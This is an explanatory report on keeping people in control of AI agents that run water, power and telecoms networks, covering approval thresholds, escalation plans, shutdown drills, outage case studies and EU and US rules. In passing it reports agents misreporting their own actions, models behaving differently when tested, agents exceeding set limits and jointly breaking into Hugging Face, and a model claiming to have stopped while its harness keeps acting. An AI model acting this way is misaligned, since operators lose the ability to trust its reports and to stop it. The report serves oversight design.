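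Power companies could already use conformal prediction for forecasts. Christopher Kath and Florian Ziel tested it on three series of short-term electricity prices in 2021 and found the prediction ranges both narrow and reliable. But a price forecast is much easier to check than an agent's decision about when to ask for help. Al-Refai and colleagues found no field-specific safety guarantees that would hold under changed conditions or an attack in power systems, communication networks or two other fields. Until such guarantees exist, an uncertainty threshold can add requests for approval, but it shouldn't override a prohibition or remove a required approval.

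### Graduated autonomy

Companies can start with strict approval requirements and relax them as they gain experience. The Singapore Consensus, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, supports this approach in its companion report on AI agents. The report recommends that developers use an agent's demonstrated performance when deciding whether to relax approval requirements, but does not specify how long or varied the agent's track record should be.

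*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Relaxing approval requirements moves the user from approver to observer. The paper also suggests certificates that would govern how autonomously an agent may act. For infrastructure, a certificate would have to cover a specific version of the agent, the actions it may take and the conditions in which it was tested.

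*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that if users always approve a type of action, developers should consider letting the agent perform it without asking. But constant approval may only mean that users have stopped reading the requests. Randall Degges of the software company Snyk proposes a better check in IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026). A company would record the agent's decisions, have a person judge whether she would have made the same ones, and consider removing her from the loop as agreement approached 100%. However, the agreement rate counts harmless and dangerous disagreements equally, and it can't reveal mistakes that the person and the agent share.

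A company should assess the agent on its proposals as well as the outcomes. If operators refused ten dangerous proposals in a year, those proposals should count against the agent even if the network had no accidents.

### The rule of three

Even a record with no mistakes says little about rare ones. Suppose an agent has taken *n* independent actions under the same conditions without an error. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

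*p* = 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If the true error rate were above 3/*n*, there would be a less than 5% chance of seeing *n* trials without an error, so statisticians treat 3/*n* as the highest rate reasonably consistent with the evidence.

| Actions without an error | Error rate the record can't rule out |
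|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

In the dosing example, review was worth its cost if more than about 1 in 670 proposals were wrong. The company would therefore need about 2,000 correct proposals in a row before it had good evidence for dropping the review. At one proposal a day, that would take five and a half years. If a mistake could cost £50 million instead of £50,000, the company would need about a thousand times as many correct proposals.

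The count also overstates the evidence if the actions are alike. Ten thousand dose changes in a dry summer are poor evidence of how the agent handles a flood. If only 20 of the recorded changes were made during floods, the rule allows for an error rate of up to about 15% in floods, even though the overall record looks excellent. Undetected mistakes would weaken the evidence further.

Zhang and colleagues want evidence from rare operating conditions rather than from running hours. They compare autonomy to the setting of a protective relay, which engineers choose for a particular installation and check again when something changes. In their scheme, an agent whose memory or tools have changed needs a new check, because it is no longer the agent the company tested.

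| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence that Zhang and colleagues require |
|---|---|---|
| A1: read only | Retrieve permitted information | The source of each item is on record, and people can replay the search |
| A2: advisory | Also pose permitted kinds of problem and give advice | People can explain why they accepted or rejected its advice |
| A3: bounded planning | Also relax permitted constraints in a plan, without carrying it out | In rare conditions, it relaxes constraints according to their physical importance |
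| A4: bounded action | Also act within a set range and make a limited number of commitments | Every step stays within limits, and no commitments conflict |
| A5: supervised autonomy | Use all of these powers | In drills under rare conditions, staff take over successfully |

The scheme is a proposal, and the few energy agents that Zhang and colleagues found had completed such work only on simulators. But it has a large advantage over simply counting successes, because a company can use a simulator to create rare conditions and run thousands of storms in a week. However, the tests will include only storms that engineers thought of. They may also make the agent look better than it is, since Bengio and colleagues warn that some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently. The simulated record should therefore support a small increase in autonomy on the live network, followed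 by another check.

Lowering autonomy requires much less evidence than raising it. One serious mistake is enough to show that the error rate is not zero, and an update to the model makes much of the old record irrelevant. In either case, a company can immediately start requiring approval again and investigate afterwards.

### Can approval keep up?

Some security executives think companies can't rely on human approval in the long term. IT Brew reported that Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of information security, told a conference in March 2026 that it was "not the solution for the long-term, certainly on scaled operations". She said companies rely least on controls that depend on human behaviour, and prefer technical ones that they can prove over time. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud said people were too slow to approve many of the defences against an attack by AI agents. PayPal has removed people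 from some defensive decisions in which it has high confidence.

Official and scientific bodies agree that people cannot approve every action an agent takes. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows is impractical at scale. Bengio and colleagues also cite work at Google DeepMind on how attackers might target the reviewers, either by deliberately flooding them with requests until they stop reading or by making a dangerous action look harmless in the summary.

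Having a person approve every action can take too long. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each review takes three minutes, the company needs 100 hours of reviewing a day. If only 1% of the actions have a high impact and the company reviews just those 20, it needs one hour. Reviewing them lets a person use information that the agent lacks, such as a phone call from a hospital whose backup generator has failed. It also keeps the reviewer in practice at making the decisions she would have to make without the agent.

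Other security staff at the same conference were more cautious than Smith. Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx doubted that organisations with immature security were ready to let AI control it. David Boda, of the British building society Nationwide, said he would not let an agent lead its defence today, but wanted to make that possible in future in case criminals started using the technology. These speakers all work in cybersecurity, where attackers determine how fast defenders must act. Their argument about speed applies to fewer decisions on power and water networks, where a planned switching operation or a new dosing range can often wait an hour.

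The case for having a person approve every high-impact action is weakest in an emergency, when many requests arrive at once. A storm might produce 200 in an hour, enough to occupy ten reviewers without a break. An operator working alone will either delay urgent repairs or approve requests without reading them. Grouping the requests would let her approve one restoration plan for a district, with limits on which switches the agent may use, which customers must keep their power and when it must seek her approval again. She would then make perhaps ten decisions instead of 200, and could spend six minutes on each.

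Approving a plan gives a reviewer less control over each step, and it works only if software outside the agent enforces the plan's limits. A company could also prepare and test common restoration plans before the storm season, and call in more reviewers when a storm approaches. If it can do neither, it should give the agent no more high-impact work than the staff on duty can properly review on their worst day.

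## How does control pass from an agent back to people?

Requiring approval is useful only if the request reaches somebody who can decide in time. Escalation means passing a decision from an agent to a person, or from one person to another with more authority. A company has to plan how escalation will work and how its staff would stop the agent and run the network themselves.

### An escalation from start to finish

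Suppose that at 2 a.m. a storm upstream makes the river much cloudier than any water in a dosing agent's training data. Engineers have worked out that poorly treated water would take 60 minutes to reach the tank that supplies customers, so a new dose has to work within that time. An operator needs up to 15 minutes to review the new dose, and the dose takes another 15 minutes to work, which leaves 30 minutes to find an operator.

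| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 2:00 a.m. | The cloudiness passes the intervention threshold. The agent stops changing the dose and sends its proposal to the operator on duty, with an audible alarm |
| 2:10 | If she has not answered, the system phones the shift manager |
| 2:20 | If he has not answered either, it phones the engineer on call |
| 2:30 | If nobody has answered, a simple controller applies a flood dose that engineers chose before the storm |
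| 2:45 | If somebody has answered but not decided, the simple controller does the same |

The last row prevents the common mistake of stopping the clock when somebody acknowledges the alarm. An operator may press "acknowledge" to silence the noise and then turn to something else. The clock should also run on equipment outside the agent, and an instrument that measures the treated water should be able to start the same chain of calls if the agent misses the problem.

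If the system calls *n* people in turn and gives each a time *a* to answer, and the review takes *r* and the action takes *x* to work, the plan fits a time budget *T* only if

*n*·*a* + *r* + *x* ≤ *T*

If the company had 45 minutes instead of 60, it would have time to call only one of the three people. It could then call all three at once, provided they know who decides if more than one answers.

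If each of the three people has a 90% chance of answering, independently of the others, all three will fail to answer once in 1,000 times. But a storm that knocks out the mobile network could make all three unreachable at once, so at least one of the calls should use a radio or a landline.

### When nobody answers

The company must also decide what happens if nobody answers. The agent can hold (leave things as they are), hand over to a fallback, or proceed with its proposal.

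Holding is right when waiting does little harm. If an agent proposes opening a valve between two supply zones to save electricity, the valve can stay shut until morning. In the storm, the works needs the fallback instead, because the old dose no longer suits the water.

An agent can be right to proceed without a human response when delay is harmful and a mistake is easy to reverse. For example, if a security agent sees an intruder copying files from an ordinary office computer, it could give an analyst two minutes to object and isolate the machine if the analyst doesn't. If the agent is wrong, an employee temporarily loses access.

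When no one is there to respond, "proceed unless somebody objects" is the same as acting without approval. A company should therefore use this default only for actions that it would let the agent take alone. An attacker may also be able to prevent objections by blocking the messages.

### What the approver needs to see

The person who answers at 2:10 has probably not been watching the river. If the screen shows only "Approve new dose?", she can do little but trust the agent. She needs to see the action in physical terms, such as the current dose, the proposed dose and how long the change would last.

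She also needs a prediction she can check, for example that the treated water should be half as cloudy within 40 minutes. If it isn't, she knows to reconsider. The alternatives should include reducing the flow through the works and using the engineers' flood dose, with the main drawback of each. The screen should also show how much time is left and what will happen if she does nothing.

Some of the measurements must reach the operator without passing through the agent. Joo and Kim's agents reported set-point changes they had never made, so an agent's summary can't be the only evidence for what the agent proposes. At a waterworks, the operator could look at a separate cloudiness meter or ask a colleague to test a jar of water.

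An independent measurement can still be too coarse to help. During an outage at the Australian mobile operator Optus in September 2025, 66 callers reached the emergency service through other companies' networks. Telstra, which answers emergency calls in Australia, had its own dashboards, but iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra could not detect 66 extra calls spread over three regions and 14 hours.

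### The Optus emergency-call outage

The Optus outage shows how a company can receive many warnings without any of them reaching someone who acts on them, though it did not involve AI. On 18 September 2025, 605 Optus customers tried to call Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, while part of the network was blocking the calls. Only 150 got through, according to Australian telecommunications society TelSoc's account of the independent review by Kerry Schott. Reports differ on whether two or four deaths were linked to the outage.

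The incident at Optus began with a firewall upgrade. Engineers normally left this type of firewall connected during the work, but one at Optus decided to isolate it "to err on the side of caution". They had to divert the traffic before isolating it, but the instructions did not clearly say so. Nokia, the contractor, chose an old procedure that left out the diversion, and three reviewers missed the omission. Nokia then told Optus that it would go ahead that night. It received no reply and went ahead, so in effect the default was to proceed without an answer.

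During the Optus outage, ordinary calls soon went through by another route, but emergency calls did not. Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage* reports the times given in Optus's submission to a Senate inquiry, and TelSoc describes how staff responded to the warnings.

| Time on 18 September | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12:17 a.m. | Nokia begins blocking new calls through the gateway | The first emergency call fails a minute later |
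| By about 12:50 | Alerts appear at both companies | Nokia blames the planned work; Optus opens a ticket and asks Nokia about it, but nobody investigates |
| After the change | Checks show more calls failing | Engineers miss the increase |
| From 10:13 | At least five customers report that they can't reach Triple Zero | Call-centre staff follow a script and do not escalate |
| 1:15 p.m. | The ambulance service in South Australia starts calling Optus | Optus tests emergency calls |
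| 1:51 | Optus declares a major incident | Optus and Nokia prepare to reverse the change |
| 2:31 | Nokia unlocks the gateway | Emergency calls work again |

Once Optus declared an incident, it restored the calls in 40 minutes. If engineers had investigated the first alerts and responded as quickly, they could have ended the outage before 2 a.m. Finding the right people at night might have taken longer, but there were more than 13 hours to spare.

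Senior staff also received wrong information. At 2:51 p.m., the chief executive heard that the outage had blocked ten calls. Nokia then searched its records and found no failed emergency calls, because the calls had never reached the part of the network that keeps those records. By 7:50 p.m., engineers had used another method to find 100 affected customers. Staff began phoning to check on them at 8:34, six hours after the repair, and learned of the first death nine minutes later.

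Optus's crisis team did not meet until the next morning. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports the review's finding that network staff had kept control of the incident and not recognised how serious it was. Schott thought nobody would read one of the company's crisis manuals in a crisis because it was more than 40 pages long. The notice to the government also went to the wrong email address, as SBS News reports in *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says*.

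Schott attributed the failure to a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on an engineer's blog about system failures, disputes this. It points out that Nokia's engineers correctly carried out the procedure that colleagues had chosen and reviewed. It also criticises Schott's review for not asking why the alerts had seemed harmless, since planned work often sets off alarms.

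The blog's objection affects what a company should change, because telling staff to be more careful would leave the next alert just as ambiguous. A better rule would be to treat an alarm during planned work as real until a test shows otherwise. In this case, the test was a single call from the affected area. Call-centre staff also needed a direct way to report a suspected emergency-call failure to the network engineers.

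Optus now makes about 2,000 test calls a day across small regions, and can find failed calls in about 90 minutes instead of 12 hours, according to TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026). Australia has roughly 340 regions of this size. If Optus spread the calls evenly, each region would get one about every four hours, so a test call could still take hours to reveal a local failure. In July 2026, the communications regulator ACMA (2026) took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of the emergency-call rules.

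### Stopping an agent

An operator may decide to take the work away from an agent altogether. Telling it to stop is not enough, because it may have commands on the way to the plant and other agents working for it. A full stop has five parts:

1. **Halt new actions.** The gateway between the agent and the plant refuses all its further commands, whatever the agent does.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** Staff cancel the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. Some keys keep working until they expire, so each system has to check whether a key is still valid.
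3. **Cancel queued commands.** A pump change that the agent scheduled for 4 a.m. may already be stored in the SCADA server or a local controller, where it will run without the agent.
4. **Stop its sub-agents.** These are agents that it started to do parts of the job. They may have their own credentials, and other agents may still be acting on its earlier messages.
5. **Confirm the state of the plant.** Operators check valves, breakers and pumps with instruments that do not depend on the agent, and send somebody to look if the readings disagree.

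An immediate halt can leave a job half done. If an agent is moving a district to another power line and is stopped after disconnecting the old line but before connecting the new one, the district is left without power. Engineers should mark the points in each sequence where it is safe to stop, and the operator needs to see which steps are complete so that she can finish the sequence or reverse it.

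The *Agentic AI addendum introduction* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls for kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning, to contain harm and restore the last known safe state. It also warns that an agent may keep its access if staff do not remove the agent properly. On a physical network, the last known safe state may no longer be safe. For example, if a river has flooded since an agent took over dosing at a water treatment plant, returning to the chemical dose used before the flood would be a mistake.

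Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), reports that in August 2026 an AI assistant booking a gym class for its user removed another customer from the waiting list and could not reverse the change. A water network operator would have to find every such change before correcting it. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) describes a small survey in which 11 of 25 technology and security leaders admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what agents had done across their systems.

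### Why cutting the power can cause harm

Shutting down an AI agent may disrupt equipment that depends on it. CISA and its partners want AI systems that can "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations", according to Inside Telecom's *CISA, Five Eyes Partners Guidance on AI Integration in OT Systems*.

Engineers choose a safe state for each piece of equipment. A valve that supplies fuel to a burner usually closes when it loses power, while one that supplies cooling water usually opens. Other valves stay in their last position. If a company cuts the power to a chlorine dosing pump but the water keeps flowing, untreated water flows towards customers.

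Stopping a large pump abruptly can also damage the pipes. When moving water suddenly changes speed, the change in pressure is approximately

Δ*p* = *ρ*·*c*·Δ*v*

where *ρ* is the density of water, *c* is the speed at which a pressure wave travels along the pipe and Δ*v* is the change in the water's speed. Water has a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, and the wave may travel at about 1,000 metres a second. If the flow drops by 1 metre a second, the pressure changes by a million pascals, or 10 bar. The water main in the earlier example could safely take only 6 bar in total. Pressure first falls beyond the pump, and the returning wave can then burst the pipe. Slowing the pump gradually avoids most of this.

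An operator therefore needs a way to remove the agent while leaving the pump and its local controller (PLC) running. This is easiest if the agent only chooses set points, because the PLC will hold the last one. She must still check that this value is sensible, since the agent may have been changing it when she intervened.

### Taking over without a jolt

Where an agent controls the pump's speed directly, the operator needs to be able to take over without a sudden change in speed, which engineers call bumpless transfer. Suppose the agent is running the pump at 80% of full speed, but the hand control is still at 50% from its last use. Switching to manual would immediately slow the pump. To prevent this, the hand control continuously follows the agent's output, so it starts at 80% when the operator takes over, and she can adjust the speed from there.

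Handing the pump back to an automatic controller needs similar care. A common type of controller calculates the pump speed *u* as

*u* = *K*·*e* + *I*

Here *e* is the difference between the set point and the measured pressure, and *K* determines how strongly the controller reacts to it. *I* is a running correction that the controller builds up from past differences. If the operator has the pump at speed *u*ₘ, the controller must start with

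*I* = *u*ₘ − *K*·*e*

Suppose she is running the pump at 70%, the pressure is 0.5 bar too low, and *K* is 10 percentage points per bar. The first term is then 5%, so the controller should start with *I* at 65%. If *I* were still 40% from the day before, the pump would drop from 70% to 45% as soon as the controller took over.

A smooth transfer keeps the agent's last output, so it is the wrong choice when that output is dangerous. If an agent has set a pump to run dangerously fast, the operator needs a separate control that slows the pump to a safe speed as quickly as possible without damaging the pipes.

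### Stand-down drills

In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed that organisations test all this before they give an agent any access to their systems. In a stand-down drill, staff tell an agent to stop, then check that it has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. The article also recommends testing agents together if they will work together. Agents in tests have not always respected the limits people set for them, and those that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted together.

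The article distinguishes the AI model from its harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. A model may reply convincingly that it has stopped while the harness keeps carrying out the model's actions. The drill should therefore measure the agent's access and activity directly rather than rely on what the agent reports.

A water company could run the drill on a simulator. Staff would let several agents start a job, then order them to stop at an awkward moment, while some commands were still queued. They would record how long after the order the last command reached the simulated plant, then check whether each agent's old credentials still worked. Meanwhile, operators would take over and keep the water within its limits. If the last command arrived four minutes after the order, the company could not rely on this stop to prevent harm that develops in two minutes.

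A few successful drills do not prove much. Ten successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of about one in four. Some models behave differently when tested, so a drill is better evidence that locks outside the agent work than that the agent will obey. The company should repeat the drill after changes to the model, its tools or the plant.

Most organisations seem to be far from this. In the survey Faye describes, none of the 19 respondents that regularly used agents let them take high-risk actions without human involvement, but only 4 of all 25 respondents had tested how they would respond to an AI incident. The sample is too small to give reliable percentages and was not limited to infrastructure.

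### When engineers lose their tools too

People who take over from an automated system need a way into the network that still works when that system fails. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, which many companies and governments depend on, had trouble with this on 19 and 20 October 2025. The failed system was ordinary automation, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* mentions no AI model.

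Programs find a service on the internet by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a numerical address. At AWS, one program wrote plans for the addresses of a large database service, and three copies of another program put the plans into effect. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in effect, but then ran into long delays, during which a second copy applied a much newer plan. The first copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second copy was clearing away outdated plans, so it deleted the old plan, which left the service with no addresses. The automation could not repair this, so engineers had to do it by hand.

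An operator's approval can go out of date before the agent acts on it. If she approves a switching plan at 2:00 and the agent carries it out at 2:40, the grid may have changed in between. Approvals should expire, and software outside the agent should check the conditions again just before each step.

AWS's engineers found the cause in 50 minutes. The fault had also broken some of their internal tools, which they repaired with temporary fixes after another 37 minutes. They restored the missing addresses at 2:25 a.m., less than three hours after the failure began, but the outage lasted for almost 12 more. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had such a large backlog that tasks expired before they could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before finding that limiting new work and restarting selected machines cleared the backlog.

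Later, another automatic system began removing healthy equipment from service because its tests were giving unreliable results. Engineers switched off that function for four and a half hours. After the outage, AWS also disabled its DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

For more than an hour and a half, many AWS customers could not sign in to the web page where they manage their systems, and for nearly three hours they could not open a support request. A utility that ran an agent on AWS might have been unable to reach the controls for stopping it. In that case, its operators would have needed a switch on their own site to cut the agent off from the plant.

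In October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres, and the outage that followed shows how hard it is to make access independent. The company had a separate "out-of-band" network for reaching its equipment in an emergency, but Facebook (2021) reports that this was also down. On site, the security measures designed to keep intruders out also made it hard for engineers to change the routers. Facebook still thought these measures were worth a slower recovery from a rare failure.

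That trade-off is harder to accept on a power or water network, where a delay can put people in danger. A utility could keep emergency keys and passwords in a sealed safe on site, record every use and practise with them. It also needs door locks, phones and staff lists that work without its main network.

Facebook's engineers were better prepared for the restart. Electricity use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and switching everything on at once could have overloaded electrical equipment and caused new crashes. The company had practised restarting in "storm" drills, in which it deliberately took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It had never rehearsed losing the entire network that links its data centres, but the engineers had enough experience to bring services back in stages.

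### How long can each sector run by hand?

How control passes back to people depends on what has failed. Losing an agent that suggests set points may make little difference for weeks, because operators can choose the set points themselves. If the supervisory system fails, staff have to travel to each site. If local controllers and protection fail, much of the equipment can't run safely.

On a power grid, people can do the switching by hand, but they can't do the job of relays or the automatic controls on generators. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored supply within about six hours. The rest of the grid was still working, and the companies had people who knew how to do this. Restarting a whole country's grid that way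 would be much harder.

Water companies usually have more time because they store water. In November 2023, attackers took over a controller at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the water authority's staff ran the station by hand. Running a whole network by hand would take far more people. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each. Staffing 40 pumping stations, at one post each, would take about 170 people, before allowing for illness and holidays.

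Telecoms networks depend on machines to route every call and message, so nobody can run one by hand. If an agent fails, engineers can instead freeze the network in its current configuration and leave all the radio equipment on overnight. This wastes electricity but keeps the service running until a fault or a surge in demand requires a change.

Government offices can go back to paper for some work, but backlogs grow quickly. An office that receives 1,000 applications a day and can process 300 by hand will have 7,000 waiting after ten working days. When ransomware hit Ireland's public health service in May 2021, hospitals used pen and paper, and the service needed about four months to recover all its servers.

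These figures can also get worse after a company installs an agent, and not only because staff lose practice. An agent that recalculates every minute might keep tanks lower or power lines more heavily loaded than a person safely could. If it fails, operators take over a network with less room for error than the one they used to run. A company can prevent this by limiting the agent to conditions that the staff on duty could manage by hand, and by regularly testing whether they can do so during normal operation.

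## What do laws and official guidance require?

Most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary. Few binding rules mention AI agents, and the most detailed, the European Union's AI Act, will not impose its oversight duties on infrastructure until December 2027. In the meantime, companies must follow older laws on qualified staff, cyber security and the quality of their service, which apply whether a person or a machine does the work. Governments have also published detailed advice about agents, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

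### When the EU counts a system as high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under point 2 of the Act's Annex III, these include AI systems that serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Public telecoms networks count as digital infrastructure. Government networks are not listed as a category, although other points in the annex cover some government uses of AI, such as deciding who may receive benefits.

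The organisation using the system must also be a "critical entity", according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of draft European Commission guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Each member state gives this status to its most important operators under a 2022 directive. The same dosing agent could therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, changed the AI Act's definition of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that only improve performance, efficiency or convenience do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

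The Commission's draft guidelines date from May, before the Omnibus became law, and they take a narrower view. According to McCann FitzGerald, they require a system to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly. The European Commission gives these examples, among others:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| An AI pressure sensor that monitors a water supply | Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems |
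| Finding anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown | Warning grid operators of a possible outage, as one precaution among several |
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting the load on a digital network |

The two grid examples are hard to tell apart, since both systems look for problems and leave the decision to a person. The Commission excludes the outage warning because the grid can operate safely without it. It also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances because the link to any harm is indirect, although the Commission accepts that bad forecasts could affect grid stability.

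These examples are not binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A dosing agent, a grid adviser and a cyber-defence agent

A supplier could describe a dosing agent as a tool for saving chemicals, which would make it an optimisation system. But the agent may still qualify because a wrong dose could make people ill. If independent instruments would stop unsafe water from leaving the works whatever the agent did, the company could argue that the agent's failure endangers nobody, as in the pipeline example. That gives companies a good reason to build independent protection, but a company could also avoid the Act's oversight duties by relying on protection that has never had a real test.

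The Act's explanatory notes, called recitals, make the dosing agent harder to classify. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. A dosing controller is part of the treatment process itself, so it may not fit that description. Until a regulator or court settles the point, it is safer for a company to treat the agent as high-risk.

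A grid adviser is probably not high-risk if it forecasts demand or runs planning studies, as RTE's agents do, but it probably is if dispatchers use it to judge whether the grid is stable or when to shut something down. An adviser could shift from the first role to the second without a software change, because dispatchers come to depend on it. Classification under the Omnibus depends first on the purpose the supplier has chosen, so this shift could go unnoticed.

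The recitals exclude systems used solely for cyber security. The Commission's example is software that monitors a grid company's network and alerts staff, but has no connection to the systems that control the grid. An agent that can disconnect a pump controller goes beyond monitoring, and its mistakes could endanger people. The Omnibus's failure test might therefore cover such an agent, although the recital suggests it is excluded. A cyber-defence agent on an ordinary government server would fall outside point 2 either way.

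### What Articles 14 and 26 demand

The Act divides oversight duties between the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the "deployer", which uses it. The Omnibus left the main duties of both unchanged.

Article 14 concerns the design. The provider must make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

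- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has done;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

The EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every action an AI agent takes. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act allows fully automated operation and that its oversight measures may include built-in limits that the system cannot override. An agent that controls a dosing pump within fixed limits could satisfy Article 14 if an operator can take over the pump.

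A provider might comply with the wording of the Act's duty on over-reliance by putting a warning on the screen that the system can be wrong, without helping anyone catch a mistake. Manzey and colleagues gave their students a similar warning about an automated aid, yet many still followed its wrong diagnosis. The Act's general requirement that oversight be effective sets a higher standard, but the Act gives no figure for how effective it must be.

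Article 26 covers the deployer. A water company that uses a high-risk dosing agent must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the agent, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the company controls the agent's input data, it must make sure the data suit the agent's purpose. It must keep the agent's logs for at least six months and tell workers before using the agent in their workplace. If it has reason to think the agent is dangerous, it must stop using the agent and report the risk. The article does not specify how many agents one operator may oversee or how many requests that person may receive in an hour.

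A company can also become a provider unintentionally. If a water company buys a general office agent and adapts it to control chemical doses, and this makes the agent high-risk, the company takes on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14. Under the Omnibus, the original supplier must then share its technical documents, explain the agent's known limitations and ways of failing, and allow access for testing. The water company could learn from this that the model's training data did not include floodwater. But the supplier does not have to provide this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

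The provider of a dosing agent assesses its own compliance, and nobody outside the company has to check the design before the agent goes into use. Among the systems in Annex III of the EU AI Act, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor.

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's oversight rules suit agents poorly. They argue that the rules depend on three assumptions: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is clear. An agent that makes its own plans and picks its own tools can make all three assumptions false. They also doubt that regulators who check only occasionally can oversee such systems. Their argument is weaker for an agent that can reach only two set points through a separate safety layer, because its engineers have already fixed its boundaries. It is much stronger for an agent with broad access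 to a company's network.

### How the Digital Omnibus changed the dates

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The EU said it delayed the duties mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The new dates do not depend on when the standards are ready.

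Some parts of the Act already apply, including a requirement that companies using AI take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". The Omnibus weakened this requirement, so companies no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of AI literacy. Employers must therefore offer operators some form of help, but they do not have to show that the operators can supervise an agent.

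Systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt from Article 14 until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one AI dosing agent in November 2027 can sell identical ones later without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

It is unclear how this exemption applies to an agent whose underlying model changes every few months. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A system from before the deadline may never have had such an assessment. Some suppliers might delay useful updates to keep the exemption.

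### American grid standards

NERC's reliability standards cover the high-voltage grid and large power stations. In the United States they become binding once the federal energy regulator, FERC, approves them, and violations can lead to heavy fines.

The NERC standard PER-003 requires grid operators to fill their real-time control positions with NERC-certified staff. Another NERC standard, TOP-001, requires the company running a transmission network to keep it reliable, either by acting itself or by giving "Operating Instructions" to others. Power stations and local utilities must obey these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. TOP-001 also gives control-room operators authority to approve planned outages of their monitoring and assessment tools. If an AI assistant is one of those tools, operators can refuse to let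 a supplier take it down for maintenance during a storm.

None of these standards mentions an AI that issues commands. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an individual and an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel, so an AI system can't hold the certificate. If an agent phoned a power station and told it to reduce its output, the station would apparently have no duty under TOP-001 to obey unless an operator had authorized the order. But the definitions don't stop a company from operating its own breakers with software, as it already does with protective relays.

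The closest existing rule for such software may be PRC-012, which covers "remedial action schemes", automatic systems that detect predetermined conditions on the grid and respond, for example by disconnecting a generator or rearranging the network. Before a new or functionally changed scheme goes into service, the company must submit it to the regional reliability coordinator for review and resolve any problems the coordinator finds. The company must also test the scheme periodically. The rule could cover an AI system that responds to a fixed list of conditions, but it might not cover one that identifies problems without such a list, even though that system needs review at least as much.

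### Does change control catch a model update?

NERC's standard CIP-010 is meant to stop unapproved changes to important control computers. Under version 4, a company records a baseline for each system, including its operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. Someone must authorise any change to that baseline.

Whether this catches a supplier's new AI model depends mostly on where the model runs. If it is installed on a control-centre computer, the update will usually change a software version in the baseline. If it runs in the supplier's cloud and only sends advice to a screen, the update may change nothing on the company's computers. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a consultancy's blog post, warns that a model update can alter the recommendation an operator sees without going through the company's change process. The same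 can happen when a supplier switches on a new feature or an employee connects a tool to another data source.

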